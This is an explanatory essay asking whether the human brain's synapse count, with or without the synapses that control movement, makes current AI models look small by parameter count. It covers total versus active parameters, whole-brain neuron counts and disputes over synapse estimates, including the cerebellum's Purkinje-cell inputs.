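# Human brain capacity and AI parameter counts: does motor control change the comparison?

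## Why are brains and AI models compared by size?

The human brain contains roughly a hundred trillion synapses, the junctions through which nerve cells signal to one another. The largest AI language models of known size contain a little under three trillion parameters, the adjustable numbers that store what a model has learned. The brain's count is about thirty-six times larger, and some writers conclude from this that AI systems are still too small to match human intelligence. Others object that the comparison should exclude the synapses that control movement, because a language model has no body to move.

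Both sides usually assume that a synapse and a parameter are the same kind of thing. People pair the two because of how brains and models learn.

### Neurons, synapses and parameters

A neuron is a nerve cell that receives signals from other neurons and fires its own signal when the incoming ones add up to enough. The signals arrive through synapses, which differ in strength. Some make the receiving neuron much more likely to fire, some barely affect it, and some make it less likely to fire. These strengths change when an animal learns.

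An artificial neural network copies this arrangement in a much simplified form. Its units are small calculations rather than cells. A unit takes a list of input numbers x₁ to xₙ, multiplies each by a weight, adds up the results and passes the sum through a fixed function f:

y = f(w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + wₙxₙ + b)

The weights w and the offset b are parameters. They start at random values, and training adjusts them. A language model is trained on text divided into tokens, which are words or pieces of words. The model predicts the next token, and the training procedure compares the prediction with the actual next token, then shifts every parameter involved slightly in the direction that would have improved the prediction. This process repeats many times. *Kimi K2* (2025), the technical report on a model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, puts the main stage of training at 15.5 trillion tokens.

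In an artificial neural network, a unit corresponds to a neuron, and a weight, which is a type of parameter, corresponds to a synapse. A network of a thousand units, each with a thousand inputs, has a million weights, which store what the network has learned. Comparing neurons with parameters would therefore compare the number of cells in the brain with the number of connections in the model. Synapses are a fairer match for parameters, though how fair is disputed.

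Comparing by size is also intuitive, since more adjustable connections can store more. Press coverage often explicitly compares models to brains. When Moonshot AI released its Kimi K3.1 Pro model in October 2026, 刘 (2026) wrote in *3万亿级参数规模，全球最大开源AI大模型上新* that more parameters let a model fit more knowledge into its "brain" and so think more deeply and answer more accurately.

### Total and active parameters

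Many AI models have two parameter counts. The total count includes every parameter the model stores, while the active count includes only those it uses for any one token. The two counts are the same in a dense model, which uses every parameter for every token. Most of the largest models now use a different design, the mixture of experts. *Transformer-Based Language Models Across Domain Verticals* (2026) describes how this design replaces one large block of units in a layer with a set of smaller sub-networks, called experts, and a gating function that sends each token to only a few of them.

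Mixtral 8x7B, an older model from the French company Mistral, is small enough to work through. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) gives it 47 billion total and 13 billion active parameters, with eight experts in each layer, two of which handle any given token. The difference of 34 billion must belong to the six idle experts, which makes about 5.7 billion for each expert, summed over the layers. That leaves roughly 1.7 billion for the parts every token passes through. (The guide's own rounded breakdown has 5 billion in the shared parts, which would put the active count at 15.5 billion.)

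A mixture-of-experts model can store far more parameters than it uses per token. *Data Scarcity and Model Sparsity* (2026), which reports experiments on small models, lists one that stores 8.5 billion parameters but uses 998.3 million per token, the same number as the dense model listed beside it.

When the question is how much a system can hold, the natural counterpart to the brain's synapse count is a model's total parameter count. *The Hitchhiker's Guide* ties the amount of stored knowledge to the total parameters and the amount of computation to the active ones. A synapse count includes idle synapses as well as busy ones, so comparing the brain's hundred trillion synapses with only a model's active parameters is inconsistent.

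### How large current models are

Developers of open-weight models publish the parameters for download, so outsiders can check the count. Four large open-weight models appeared in the last three months of 2026. Their total parameter counts come from Moonshot AI's *Kimi-K3.1-Pro* page, Mediasat's *MiniMax Unveils M4 AI Model Built for Huawei Chips, Not Nvidia* (2026), Mistral's documentation, and Mint's *Meta wants to challenge China's AI dominance* (2026). The active parameter count for the Moonshot model comes from TechNode's *Moonshot AI releases Kimi K3.1 Pro model weights* (2026).

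| Model | Developer | Total parameters | Active parameters | 100 trillion synapses divided by the total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kimi K3.1 Pro | Moonshot AI | 2.8 trillion | about 104 billion | 36 |
| M4 | MiniMax | 2.74 trillion | 66 billion | 36 |
| Mistral Large 4 | Mistral | 1.05 trillion | 49 billion | 95 |
| Muse Spark Open | Meta | 816 billion | 42 billion | 123 |

Two entries need a qualification. MiniMax launched M4 on 3 December but hoped to release the weights within a few weeks, after safety reviews, so the parameter count was still the company's own claim. For Mistral Large 4, Stanciuc (2026), in *Mistral releases open weights for its 1 trillion-parameter Large 4 model*, gives 52 billion active parameters, while Mistral's documentation gives 49 billion. That difference is too small to affect a comparison with the brain, but the choice between total and active parameters does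 affect it. Kimi K3.1 Pro is 36 times smaller than the brain by total parameters and nearly a thousand times smaller by active parameters.

These figures also go out of date quickly. Kimi K2, released in July 2025, had 1 trillion total parameters and 32 billion active parameters. Kimi K3 followed a year later, and its model card lists 2.8 trillion total and 104 billion active.

OpenAI, Anthropic and Google do not publish the sizes of their leading closed models. OhmyNews' *AI에이전트, 딥시크·텐센트·알리바바의 세 가지 답안지* notes that Alibaba did not disclose the size of its Qwen4-Max Preview either. The numbers in circulation are guesses. In *The data black hole at the center of AI*, the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel puts frontier models at "roughly ~5T" parameters without citing a source. If he is right, the brain is larger by a factor of twenty. The factor would be fifty if the true figure were 2 trillion, and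 ten if it were 10 trillion.

Outsiders' estimates of parameter counts can be far off. Before Kimi K3's weights were released, *Kimi K3 reveals how a giant frontier AI model works* estimated that 50 billion of the model's parameters were active per token, less than half of the 104 billion on the model card. The error probably came from multiplying the 2.8 trillion total parameters by 16/896, because the model routes each token to 16 of its 896 experts. That gives exactly 50 billion, but it leaves out the attention layers and the shared experts, which process every token. Kimi K3's total parameter count and number of experts were already public, whereas closed models disclose neither.

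### Three meanings of "underparameterised"

"Underparameterised" means "having too few parameters", but people use three different standards for what counts as too few. Evidence that a system falls short of one standard may not show that it falls short of another.

Sometimes the claim is only that AI models are smaller than a human brain. This depends on the number of synapses and parameters, and on how many parameters one synapse counts as. If each synapse counts as one parameter, the brain is 10 to 100 times larger than every model in the table. This difference alone does not imply anything about what a model can do.

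A stronger claim is that a model is too small for a particular task, meaning that with the same training and more parameters it would do the task better. A poor result is not enough to show this, because results also depend on training. Stanciuc reports scores that Mistral published for Terminal-Bench 4.0, a test of coding work in a command-line terminal. Mistral Large 4 scored 41%, while Kimi K3, which has more than two and a half times as many parameters, scored 21%. Three weeks earlier, Mistral's model had scored 28%. It then went through a further round of reinforcement learning, in which a model practises tasks and training strengthens whatever led to success. Reinforcement learning changes the values of a model's parameters but normally doesn't add any. One benchmark chart from a company with a stake in the result is weak evidence for ranking the two models, but the rise from 28% to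 41% is enough to show that a model can do badly at a task for reasons other than size.

The remaining claim is about sample efficiency, or how little data a learner needs to reach a given level of performance. A model might be large enough to store everything it has to know but still too small to learn it from as little data as a person does. Larger models tend to need less data for the same result, so the idea seems reasonable, but Patel rejects it as an explanation for the human advantage.

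A writer can easily start with the brain's hundred trillion synapses and end by predicting that larger AI models will reason better or learn faster. The synapse count is relevant to whether models are smaller than brains, but it does not establish those predictions, which may still be true.

### The cat and the objection from movement

The best-known size comparison of recent years came in February 2024, when Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, told an interviewer that a house cat has about 800 million neurons, that multiplying by 2,000 gives the number of synapses, and that a synapse is equivalent to a parameter. That makes 1.6 trillion parameters. An article in the *Observer* compared this with the rumoured size of OpenAI's GPT-4, which was nearly the same at 1.76 trillion parameters (eight models of 220 billion each).

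LeCun argued that AI models lacked something other than size. By his comparison, the largest models had reached the size of a cat's brain, yet a cat still understood the physical world and planned its actions far better than they did.

*LLM vs. a cat?* (2024), a post on the linguistics blog Language Log, discussed the interview. The linguist Mark Liberman remarked in it that a synapse, together with the cells it joins, is a much more complicated system than one parameter, and that this complexity probably matters. Two readers raised a different objection. Topher Cooper wrote that most of a cat's neural network has nothing to do with the abilities being compared. A language model does not have to keep a heart beating, coordinate walking or keep track of where its limbs are, and any part of it that contributes nothing to intelligent behaviour is a failure of training. Another reader, who signed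 as Y, also noted that a cat's neurons handle "motor control, vision, hearing".

The everyday form of the motor-control objection is that a brain uses much of its capacity to run a body, which a language model doesn't have. On this view, comparing the two as thinkers requires first subtracting the part of the brain that runs the body.

Liberman replied to Y that LeCun meant neural networks in general, which engineers have long used for images and sound and increasingly use to control robots. This is a reasonable defence of LeCun's wider argument, but it does not justify the arithmetic, because the 1.76 trillion parameters belonged to a language model that had no body to control.

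The objection is also imprecise. Neither reader offered a figure, and Cooper's "most" includes heartbeat, the sense of where the body is, and the timing of the senses as well as movement. Y's list adds sight and hearing. The senses are harder to account for than the limbs because many current models accept images. The parts of these models dedicated to vision are tiny. Mistral Large 4's vision encoder, the component that turns an image into a form the rest of the model can use, has 1.6 billion parameters, about 0.15% of the model's total. Kimi K3's has 401 million, closer to 0.01%. These percentages understate how much of each model is used for vision, since the rest of the network also processes the encoder's output. A reader who subtracts vision from the brain must therefore decide how much to subtract from the model, a problem that doesn't arise when subtracting only movement.

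The effect of the subtraction also depends on the animal. The cat's brain and the language model had about equal counts, so subtracting the synapses that control movement leaves the model ahead, and Cooper counted this in the model's favour. This also makes LeCun's puzzle harder, because size then explains even less of the cat's superiority. The human brain starts far ahead, and the subtraction narrows its lead by an amount that depends on the motor share, which here means the fraction of the brain's synapses that serve the control of movement. Against a model of 2.8 trillion parameters, and at one parameter per synapse, a motor share of one half would cut the brain's lead from a factor of 36 to 18, and a share of nine tenths would cut it to between three and four. The share would have to be about 97% to erase the lead.

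To support the objection that most of the brain serves movement, one must estimate how many synapses do so and show that they contribute nothing to thought. If they do contribute, subtracting them also removes some of the capacity the subtraction was meant to isolate.

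## How many neurons and synapses does the human brain have?

Estimating what share of the brain's synapses serves movement requires a total synapse count, which is less certain than popular accounts imply. Researchers have counted the neurons in several nearly complete human brains and know the total to within about a quarter. For synapses, they have to extrapolate from small tissue samples, and published totals differ by a factor of three or more.

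### Counting neurons in dissolved tissue

For decades, textbooks said the human brain had 100 billion neurons. In IBE-UNESCO's *How many neurons do we have*, a neuroscientist recalls choosing "One Hundred Billion Neurons" as a book title. When a postdoc in the lab asked for the evidence, a literature search found nothing sound. When Suzana Herculano-Houzel and Roberto Lent informally surveyed senior neuroscientists in 2007, most believed the number was already known, but none could cite an original source (Herculano-Houzel, 2009, *The Human Brain in Numbers*).

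Researchers had counted the neurons in separate parts of the brain. The older counts add up to about 85 billion, and newer ones for the cortex and the cerebellum raise the total above 120 billion. Most came from stereology, in which a researcher slices the tissue, counts cells under a microscope at systematically sampled sites, and scales up to the whole volume. This works well in structures where cells are fairly evenly spaced, but neuron density varies so much across the brain that nobody had used it to count the whole organ.

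Herculano-Houzel and Lent got round the problem in 2005 by destroying the structure first. Their method, the isotropic fractionator, has four steps:

1. The researchers preserve the brain, cut it into regions, and grind each region in a detergent solution. The detergent breaks open the cells but leaves their nuclei whole. Each cell has one nucleus, so counting nuclei amounts to counting cells.
2. They shake the liquid until the nuclei spread evenly through it. "Isotropic" refers to this evenness, which solid brain tissue lacks.
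3. They add a dye that makes DNA glow, place a drop in a counting chamber of known volume, and count the nuclei under a microscope.
4. They treat another sample with an antibody to NeuN, a protein that most neurons have in their nuclei and other brain cells lack. They then check at least 500 nuclei to see what fraction carries the label.

The number of neurons in the region follows by multiplication:

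neurons = nuclei per millilitre × millilitres of liquid × labelled fraction

Azevedo, Carvalho and colleagues (2009), in *Equal numbers of neuronal and nonneuronal cells make the human brain*, applied this method to the brains of four men aged 50, 51, 54 and 71, who had no cognitive impairment and had died of non-neurological causes. Each brain took four to six weeks to analyze. They found an average of 86.06 billion neurons per brain, with a standard deviation of 8.12 billion and a range from 78.82 to 95.40 billion. Their results by region were as follows:

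| Region | Share of brain mass | Neurons (billions) | Share of neurons | Other cells (billions) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cerebral cortex, with the white matter beneath it | 82% | 16.34 ± 2.17 | 19% | 60.84 |
| Cerebellum | 10% | 69.03 ± 6.65 | 80% | 16.04 |
| Rest of the brain | 8% | 0.69 | under 1% | 7.73 |

The first row is nearly all neocortex, but it also includes a few older structures such as the hippocampus. White matter consists mostly of nerve fibres. Grey matter, the layer that holds most of the cell bodies and synapses, makes up only 42% of the brain's mass.

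Azevedo and colleagues left some neurons out of their count. They excluded the medulla, the lowest part of the brainstem, because the autopsies had cut it at different levels. The antibody also fails to label certain kinds of neuron, including the cerebellum's Purkinje cells, so the study counted them as "other cells". Azevedo and colleagues judged these omissions too small to affect the total. That is reasonable for neurons but would be less so for synapses, because a single Purkinje cell can have up to 200,000 of them.

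### The dispute over 86 billion

Alain Goriely, a mathematician at Oxford, did not question the method. Goriely (2024), in *Eighty-six billion and counting*, asked what four brains can establish about the average human brain. He reconstructed the four values from the published mean, standard deviation and range (78.82, 79.72, 90.30 and 95.40 billion) and calculated a 95% confidence interval, the standard way of expressing how far a small sample's average may lie from the true one. With a mean of 86.1, a standard deviation of 8.1 and a multiplier of 3.182 for a sample of four, the interval is

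86.1 ± 3.182 × 8.1/√4 ≈ 86 ± 13

or 73 to 99 billion.

The only other whole-brain count appears to be from Lent's group, which used the same method on five women aged 71 to 84. It found between 62.1 and 72.1 billion neurons, with an average of 67.3 billion. The interval for that average runs from 61.5 to 73.1 billion, and its upper end is where the men's interval begins.

Goriely could not find a convincing reason for the gap. The women's brains were lighter, averaging 1,291 grams against 1,509, and scaling their neuron count up in proportion would give 78.6 billion. But among the five women, heavier brains did not have more neurons, and the second-lightest brain had the most. Age is not an obvious explanation either, since healthy people seem to lose few cortical neurons as they grow old. He also suggested that the two laboratories might have made different systematic errors, and concluded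 that nobody knows the number.

Lent was a senior author of the 2009 paper and led the group that counted cells in the women's brains. His reply, *Yes, the human brain has around 86 billion neurons* (2025), answers the complaint about sample size by stressing how complicated post-mortem work on human brains is. It also defends the use of specific markers for each type of cell and recommends using neuron numbers with caution. Christopher von Bartheld, another cell-counting specialist, replied separately. According to the blog post *86 Billion Neurons in the Human Brain Explain Our Human Nature* (2026), he conceded that it would be absurd to claim every brain has exactly 86 billion neurons, but held that rough averages are still worth having.

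Goriely's statistical argument is the stronger one, and data from nine brains cannot support a figure as precise as "around 86 billion". The dispute matters little for a comparison with AI models, because even the full range of 61 to 99 billion spans less than a factor of two, and the best synapse estimates do not use the number of neurons.

The two counting methods disagree about the neocortex. Castro-Fonseca, Morais and colleagues (2023), in *The influence of age and sex on the absolute cell numbers*, used the fractionator on 43 brains and found an average of 10.2 billion neurons in the grey matter, excluding the inner part of the temporal lobe. They put the 2009 paper's count for grey matter alone at 12.36 billion, so the commonly cited 16 billion seems to include several billion neurons from the white matter. In 1997, Bente Pakkenberg and Hans Jørgen Gundersen used stereology and found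 19 billion neurons in women and 23 billion in men.

Castro-Fonseca and colleagues, also from Lent's group, argue that fractionator results vary less from study to study. This favours the method, but a method that missed the same neurons every time would be just as consistent. *Layer-specific cellular composition of mouse primary somatosensory and human temporal cortex* still reports that modern stereology is widely regarded as the gold standard. Independent groups have checked the fractionator against stereology and other techniques and found it reliable, so neither set of numbers is easy to dismiss.

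Neuron counts also vary widely between people. The review *The uniqueness of the human brain* reports that cortical counts in the fractionator study ranged from 7.2 to 14.4 billion, all in cognitively healthy people. Normal thinking is evidently compatible with this twofold difference, which is a reason not to draw strong conclusions from a twofold difference between a brain and anything else.

### Counting synapses in thin sections

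The fractionator cannot count synapses, because a synapse has no nucleus and dissolving the tissue destroys it. A synapse is also less than a thousandth of a millimetre across, so researchers need an electron microscope to identify one reliably. They take small pieces from many places in the cortex, cut extremely thin sections, count the synapses, and convert the count to a density. Then they multiply:

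total synapses = synapses per cubic millimetre × cubic millimetres of cortex

Both synapse density and cortical volume can introduce errors into the total. A large synapse extends through more sections than a small one, so counting everything visible in a section overstates the density. Stereologists avoid this by comparing two neighbouring sections and counting only the synapses that appear in one but not the other, so every synapse has the same chance of being counted, whatever its size. Tissue also shrinks during preparation. If a piece shrinks by 10% in each direction, its volume falls to 73% of the original and its synapses look 37% denser than they were. Multiplying that density by the volume of fresh cortex overestimates the total by the same 37%.

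*Total regional and global number of synapses in the human brain neocortex* (Tang et al., 2001) reports an average of 164 trillion synapses, based on samples from all four main regions of the neocortex in five brains from young men and corrected for changes in volume. *Aging and the human neocortex* (Pakkenberg et al., 2003) gives about 150 trillion. Their agreement is weaker evidence than it would be from separate teams, because some of the same Danish stereologists worked on both papers.

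Textbook estimates are further apart. *Scale of the Human Brain*, a page from AI Impacts, a research project on the future of AI, cites one textbook that gives the cerebral cortex 10 billion neurons and 60 trillion synapses, and another that gives it 20 billion neurons and 240 trillion synapses. That is 6,000 synapses per neuron in the first and 12,000 in the second.

### One cubic millimetre of cortex

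A newer approach is to map every connection in a single block of tissue. *A petavoxel fragment of human cerebral cortex reconstructed at nanoscale resolution* (Shapson-Coe et al., 2024) describes about a cubic millimetre of temporal cortex, which surgeons had removed to reach the source of a patient's epilepsy. The researchers imaged the tissue in slices and used software to trace the cells from one slice to the next. The block contained about 57,000 cells and 150 million synapses, and the images took up 1.4 petabytes.

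At 150 million synapses per cubic millimetre, the whole cortex would have 70 to 90 trillion synapses, about half of what Tang and colleagues found. The range comes from two weights for the grey matter: an average of 485 grams in Castro-Fonseca and colleagues' sample, and about 630 grams for the larger brains in the 2009 study, calculated from that study's percentages. A gram of brain tissue takes up slightly less than a cubic centimetre, so these weights correspond to volumes of about 470,000 and 610,000 cubic millimetres.

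The block is a poor basis for overruling them because it gives a precise density for only one spot in one person who had a neurological disease, and the cortex is not uniform. Castro-Fonseca and colleagues found 18.8 million neurons per gram in the frontal lobe and 30.8 million in the occipital lobe. Nobody knows whether synapse density follows the same pattern, but a sample from one lobe cannot establish the average. Shrinkage and synapses that the software missed could also account for some of the difference. Tang and colleagues examined far less tissue in each place but drew it from the whole neocortex of several people, which is a better way to estimate a total. Mapping the entire cortex in the same detail as the block would produce about 700 exabytes of images.

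The block is more useful for checking how many synapses a cortical neuron has. Shapson-Coe and colleagues found twice as many glia (supporting cells) as neurons, so at most 19,000 of the 57,000 cells were neurons. That gives an average of roughly 8,000 or more synapses per neuron.

### The error in multiplying neurons by 7,000

A popular shortcut takes the brain's 86 billion neurons and multiplies by 7,000 synapses each:

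86 billion × 7,000 ≈ 600 trillion

In 2015, AI Impacts found a version of this calculation on Wikipedia that multiplied the older figure of 100 billion neurons by 7,000 synapses each to get 700 trillion. It traced the 7,000 to a 2005 article in the journal *Neurology*, which gave it as the average for about 20 billion neurons in the neocortex. The calculation applies that average to every neuron in the brain, but four fifths of them are in the cerebellum, and most of those are granule cells, which receive only a handful of synapses each.

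The size of the mistake is easy to see by region. The cerebellum's 69 billion neurons contribute 480 trillion of the 600 trillion synapses. At five synapses each instead of 7,000, they would contribute about a third of a trillion. Restricting the multiplication to the cortex gives

16 billion × 7,000 ≈ 110 trillion

This is much closer to the sampled totals, but it still mixes two counting methods. The figure of 7,000 synapses per neuron goes with stereology's estimate of 20 billion neurons, and multiplying the two gives 140 trillion synapses. The 7,000 was probably calculated by dividing 150 trillion synapses by 20 billion neurons, which gives 7,500. Using a lower neuron count, such as 16 billion or 10.2 billion, does not change the total number of synapses, so the average per neuron must be higher.

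Some writers also halve the product of the number of neurons and the synapses per neuron. *On human nanoscale synaptome* does so on the grounds that every synapse joins two neurons, so adding up each neuron's synapses counts each synapse twice. Halving is correct if the figure per neuron includes both the synapses a neuron receives and those it makes on others. But the 7,000 seems to come from dividing the total number of synapses by the number of neurons, in which case halving the product introduces a new error.

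Using a figure from another species is also risky. Gregg Wildenberg and colleagues compared neurons from the same layers of the visual cortex in macaques and mice. They identified nearly 6,000 synapses in 107 macaque neurons and over 9,700 in 81 mouse neurons. The macaque neurons received two to five times fewer synapses than similar mouse neurons, according to the University of Chicago's *UChicago, Argonne study finds mouse neurons have two to five times more*. The macaque brain still has more synapses overall because it has far more neurons.

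The team then trained artificial networks under limits meant to imitate the energy a brain needs to build and maintain connections. These limits made the networks sparser as they grew. This is a plausible explanation for the difference between the animals, although a simulation cannot show that evolution worked that way. The measurements cover only one part of the cortex, but they cast doubt on any calculation that applies a rodent's synapses per neuron to a human. LeCun's multiplier of 2,000 for the cat could be off by a similar factor.

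### Fewer synapses in adults than in children

Young children have more synapses than adults, and the brain removes the surplus as they grow up. According to the Wikipedia passage that AI Impacts quotes, a three-year-old has about a quadrillion synapses and an adult has between 100 and 500 trillion. That passage also applies the figure of 7,000 synapses per neuron to the whole brain, so its quadrillion figure deserves little trust. Peter Huttenlocher's electron-microscope counts from 1979 suggest a smaller change, with synapse density in the frontal cortex peaking between the ages of one and two at about 50% above the adult level.

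People become better at almost everything while their synapse count is falling, so the count does not track ability even within one person's life. The adult count is the natural choice for comparison with a fully trained model, but toddlers do much of their early learning with more synapses than adults have.

### From the neocortex to the whole brain

All the sampled synapse totals are for the neocortex, and AI Impacts knew of no convincing measurements of synapse density elsewhere in the brain. It therefore made rough estimates for the whole brain from the neocortex's share of volume and energy use. The neocortex makes up about 80% of the brain's volume, which suggests the whole brain has about 1.3 times as many synapses. It accounts for 44% of the brain's energy use, which suggests 2.3 times as many. If the neocortex has 140 trillion synapses, the whole brain would have 180 to 320 trillion.

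Neither volume nor energy use is a very good indicator, because the volume includes white matter, which has few synapses, and brain tissue also uses energy for other things. The top of the range is particularly hard to account for, because it requires 180 trillion synapses outside the neocortex. The 0.69 billion neurons that Azevedo and colleagues labelled in the rest of the brain would have only 5 trillion synapses at 7,000 each, and the granule cells' inputs add less than 1 trillion. Purkinje cells and other unlabelled neurons add more, but making up the difference would take nearly 900 million Purkinje cells with 200,000 synapses each, far more than anyone has found.

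Most of these estimates fall between 100 and 300 trillion synapses for an adult brain, and the evidence is better for the lower half of that range. Scientific American and many others give "some 100 trillion", the bottom of the range. The largest sources of error are the density of synapses in the neocortex, where figures from sampled and mapped tissue differ by about a factor of two, and the lack of direct counts in the rest of the brain. Differences between healthy people could add almost as much uncertainty.

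At the upper end of the range, the brain has 107 times as many synapses as Kimi K3.1 Pro has parameters, rather than 36 times as many. Movement would then have to account for 99% of all synapses for the remainder to equal the model's parameter count.

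## How much of the brain controls movement?

More than four fifths of the brain's neurons may help control movement, but only about an eighth to a third of its synapses do. The difference comes almost entirely from the cerebellum's billions of tiny granule cells.

Several brain regions control movement. The primary motor cortex, a strip at the back of the frontal lobe, sends commands towards the muscles, and the premotor cortex in front of it prepares those commands. The basal ganglia, clusters of neurons deep in the brain, help to select and start actions. The brainstem connects the brain to the spinal cord and controls breathing, heartbeat and posture. The cerebellum makes movements smooth and precise. It is also active during language and other mental tasks, but counting all of it as motor makes the motor-control objection as strong as possible.

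### The circuit of the cerebellum

The surface layer of the cerebellum repeats one circuit with little variation. Brunel, Hakim and Nadal (2025), in *From the perceptron to the cerebellum*, describe how a signal passes through it:

1. Mossy fibres bring in information from the senses and about the position of the body. A human cerebellum has about 250 million of them.
2. The mossy fibres contact granule cells. Each granule cell receives input from about four fibres and probably needs several of them to be active at once before it fires.
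3. The granule cell's output fibre climbs towards the surface and splits in two, like a T. Anatomists call the crossbar a parallel fibre.
4. The parallel fibre runs through the branches of a few hundred Purkinje cells and forms a synapse with about half of them. Each Purkinje cell combines its inputs and sends a signal to neurons deeper in the cerebellum. No other cell type carries signals out of the surface layer.

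Each Purkinje cell also receives a climbing fibre from the brainstem. In the standard theory, developed by David Marr, James Albus and Masao Ito, this fibre fires when the Purkinje cell's output is wrong, and its firing weakens the synapses from any parallel fibres active at that moment. Researchers have tested this by puffing air at an animal's eye. If a tone comes before every puff, the animal learns to close its eye at the tone, and blocking the cerebellum's output prevents the learned blink.

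Marr and Albus modelled the Purkinje cell as a perceptron, an early form of artificial neuron. The weights in their model are the synapses between parallel fibres and Purkinje cells, so these are the cerebellar synapses that most resemble parameters.

Marr also proposed a reason for the huge number of granule cells. Suppose two situations each activate L mossy fibres and have W of those fibres in common. One measure of how similar the two patterns are is W/L. Now suppose each granule cell responds only when a particular set of n fibres is active. The similarity between the two patterns of granule-cell activity is then

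(number of sets of n among the W shared fibres) / (number of sets of n among the L active fibres) ≈ (W/L)ⁿ

If the situations share 80% of their active fibres and n is 3, the similarity falls to about 51%. This makes it easier for a Purkinje cell to learn a different response to each situation. The arrangement needs many granule cells, each with only a few inputs. Brunel and colleagues report a calculation by Ashok Litwin-Kumar and colleagues in which four or five inputs were enough to give every granule cell its own combination of mossy fibres.

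### Counting the cerebellum's synapses

Every synapse has one receiving neuron, so adding up the inputs to each type of neuron counts each synapse once. The usual calculation covers the two main types:

granule cells: 69 billion × 4 ≈ 0.3 trillion

Purkinje cells: 15 million × 100,000 to 200,000 ≈ 1.5 to 3 trillion

The total is 2 to 3 trillion synapses, or about 2% of the 150 trillion in the neocortex. It leaves out the inputs to several rarer types of neuron, for which there are no good counts.

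The granule-cell figure is small whatever the exact numbers. Estimates range from 50 to 109 billion cells, and anatomists have found that each has three to six dendrites, the branches that receive input. Even 109 billion cells with six inputs each would have less than 0.7 trillion synapses. The Purkinje figure matters far more, and both numbers used to calculate it are probably too low.

Brunel and colleagues give the common figure of 15 million Purkinje cells. *Stereological estimation of total cell numbers* (Walløe, Pakkenberg and Fabricius, 2014) reports 28 million, from a study of 19 men's brains. Fifteen million is about right for half a cerebellum. *Delineation of Subregions in the Early Postnatal Human Cerebellum* (Fichtl, Büttner and colleagues, 2018) lists adult counts of 11 to 15 million, but these are published totals of 22 to 31 million divided by two, for comparison with single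 halves of infant cerebella.

Parallel fibres connect to a Purkinje cell at spines, tiny knobs on its dendrites. Anatomists therefore estimate the cell's inputs by multiplying the total length of its dendrites by the number of spines per micrometre (µm, a thousandth of a millimetre). Masoli, Rizza and colleagues (2025), in *The spiny relationship between parallel fibers, climbing fibers, and Purkinje cells*, trace the often-cited figure of 175,000 spines to a study of rats that used a density of 17.2 spines per µm. Most later studies of rodents found between 1 and 7, so Masoli and colleagues consider 175,000 several times too high for a rat. It is probably too low for a human, because human Purkinje cells are much larger.

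Busch and Hansel (2025), in *Non-allometric expansion and enhanced compartmentalization of Purkinje cell dendrites*, traced five human Purkinje cells branch by branch under a microscope. The dendrites of each cell had an average total length of 63,645 µm, or more than six centimetres. In the same tissue they found an average of 6.81 spines per µm, which gives

63,645 × 6.81 ≈ 430,000 spines per cell

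They give a rounder range of 400,000 to 600,000. They did not correct for tissue shrinkage, but this should make little difference to the total because shrinkage shortens the dendrites and packs the spines closer together by the same factor.

Some spines may have more than one synapse. Busch and Hansel found that about 7% had two heads. About 10% of the human spines were "spine clusters", a kind they had not seen described before, with an average of nearly five swellings each. Counting each swelling as a synapse, and starting from half a million spines, they estimate about 750,000 inputs per cell and suggest that the number could reach a million. Multiplying their measured averages directly gives only about 590,000. Some swellings may also not be synapses, because the smallest were at the limit of what the microscope could resolve.

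Masoli and colleagues estimate about 360,000 spines per human cell, with a range of 300,000 to 500,000. They say that Busch and Hansel's data disprove the old estimate of a million. The two papers disagree less than this suggests, because Masoli and colleagues count spines, while Busch and Hansel's million refers to synapses. Spines without a synapse should not change the total much, since 93% of spines in mice had one and the spines with two heads roughly made up for the rest.

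With 28 million Purkinje cells, the revised calculation is

28 million × 360,000 ≈ 10 trillion

28 million × 750,000 ≈ 21 trillion

The granule cells' inputs add only 0.3 trillion synapses, so the cerebellum has about 10 to 21 trillion in total, several times the usual estimate. That is still far too few to support the highest estimates for the whole brain.

### How reliable is the higher count?

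Five cells are a small sample, and all came from one part of the cerebellum. Busch and Hansel also chose cells with nearly complete dendrites that stood apart from their neighbours, which may not be typical. Earlier studies found much smaller cells. *Human Purkinje cells outperform mouse Purkinje cells in dendritic complexity* reports a density of only 2 spines per µm in both species. The human measurements that Masoli and colleagues list include an average dendrite length of about 20,000 µm. Multiplying these two figures gives just 40,000 spines per cell, or about 1 trillion for the whole cerebellum.

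One reason to prefer the higher count is that Busch and Hansel's method seems to count spines correctly in mice. Their mouse density, about 5 spines per µm, agrees with recent reconstructions from electron microscopy, which can show spines that a light microscope misses.

An estimate based on parallel fibres also supports a higher synapse count. If each fibre crosses 200 to 400 Purkinje cells and connects with half of them, it makes 100 to 200 synapses. With one fibre for each of the 69 billion granule cells, the total is 7 to 14 trillion synapses. This estimate doesn't depend on spine measurements. A total of 1 trillion would leave each fibre with only about 15 synapses. The number of crossings is approximate and comes largely from animal anatomy, so the estimate is too rough to distinguish 10 trillion from 20 trillion, but it makes 1 trillion implausible.

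Another objection is that many of these synapses have no detectable effect. Philippe Isope and Boris Barbour recorded from pairs of granule and Purkinje cells in slices of adult rat cerebellum. Based on the anatomy, about half the pairs should have been connected, but only about 10% produced a measurable response. This implies that 80% of the synapses were silent.

A comparison with AI models should include silent synapses, because a model's total parameter count includes weights at or near zero, which training can change. Leaving them out of the cerebellum's count alone would also be inconsistent, since the neocortex's figure of 150 trillion synapses comes from counting them under a microscope, whether or not they were active.

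### Why neurons and synapses give different answers

Adding roughly 5 trillion synapses for the deep structures to those of the neocortex and cerebellum gives a whole-brain total of 165 to 176 trillion. The cerebellum has about 80% of the brain's neurons but, by this estimate, only 6 to 12% of its synapses. Cerebellar neurons average 150 to 300 inputs each, compared with about 7,500 for neurons in the neocortex.

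Other measures give different shares. The cerebellum makes up only a tenth of the brain's mass. Sereno, Diedrichsen and colleagues (2020) compared its surface area with the neocortex's in *The human cerebellum has almost 80% of the surface area*. If the cerebellum's surface is 80% as large, it accounts for about 44% of the two combined.

All these percentages can be correct at once, so a writer who says that most of the brain controls movement has to say what "most" refers to. The claim may be true of neurons, but the cerebellum has a much smaller share of the brain's synapses than of its neurons.

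### Motor and premotor cortex

Walløe and colleagues list 1.3 billion neurons for the motor cortex, about 6% of the neocortex's total by the same counting method. If its neurons have the average number of inputs, the motor cortex has about 9 trillion synapses. This is an estimate, because nobody seems to have counted synapses across the whole human motor cortex.

The premotor cortex is harder to measure because its boundary with the rest of the frontal lobe is less clear, and there is no comparable neuron count for it. Both motor areas lie inside the frontal lobe, so together they can't be larger than it. In Walløe and colleagues' figures for men, the frontal lobe has 7.8 billion of the 23 billion neurons, or 34%. It has a larger share of the volume, 213 of 514 cubic centimetres, or 41%, because its neurons are more spread out.

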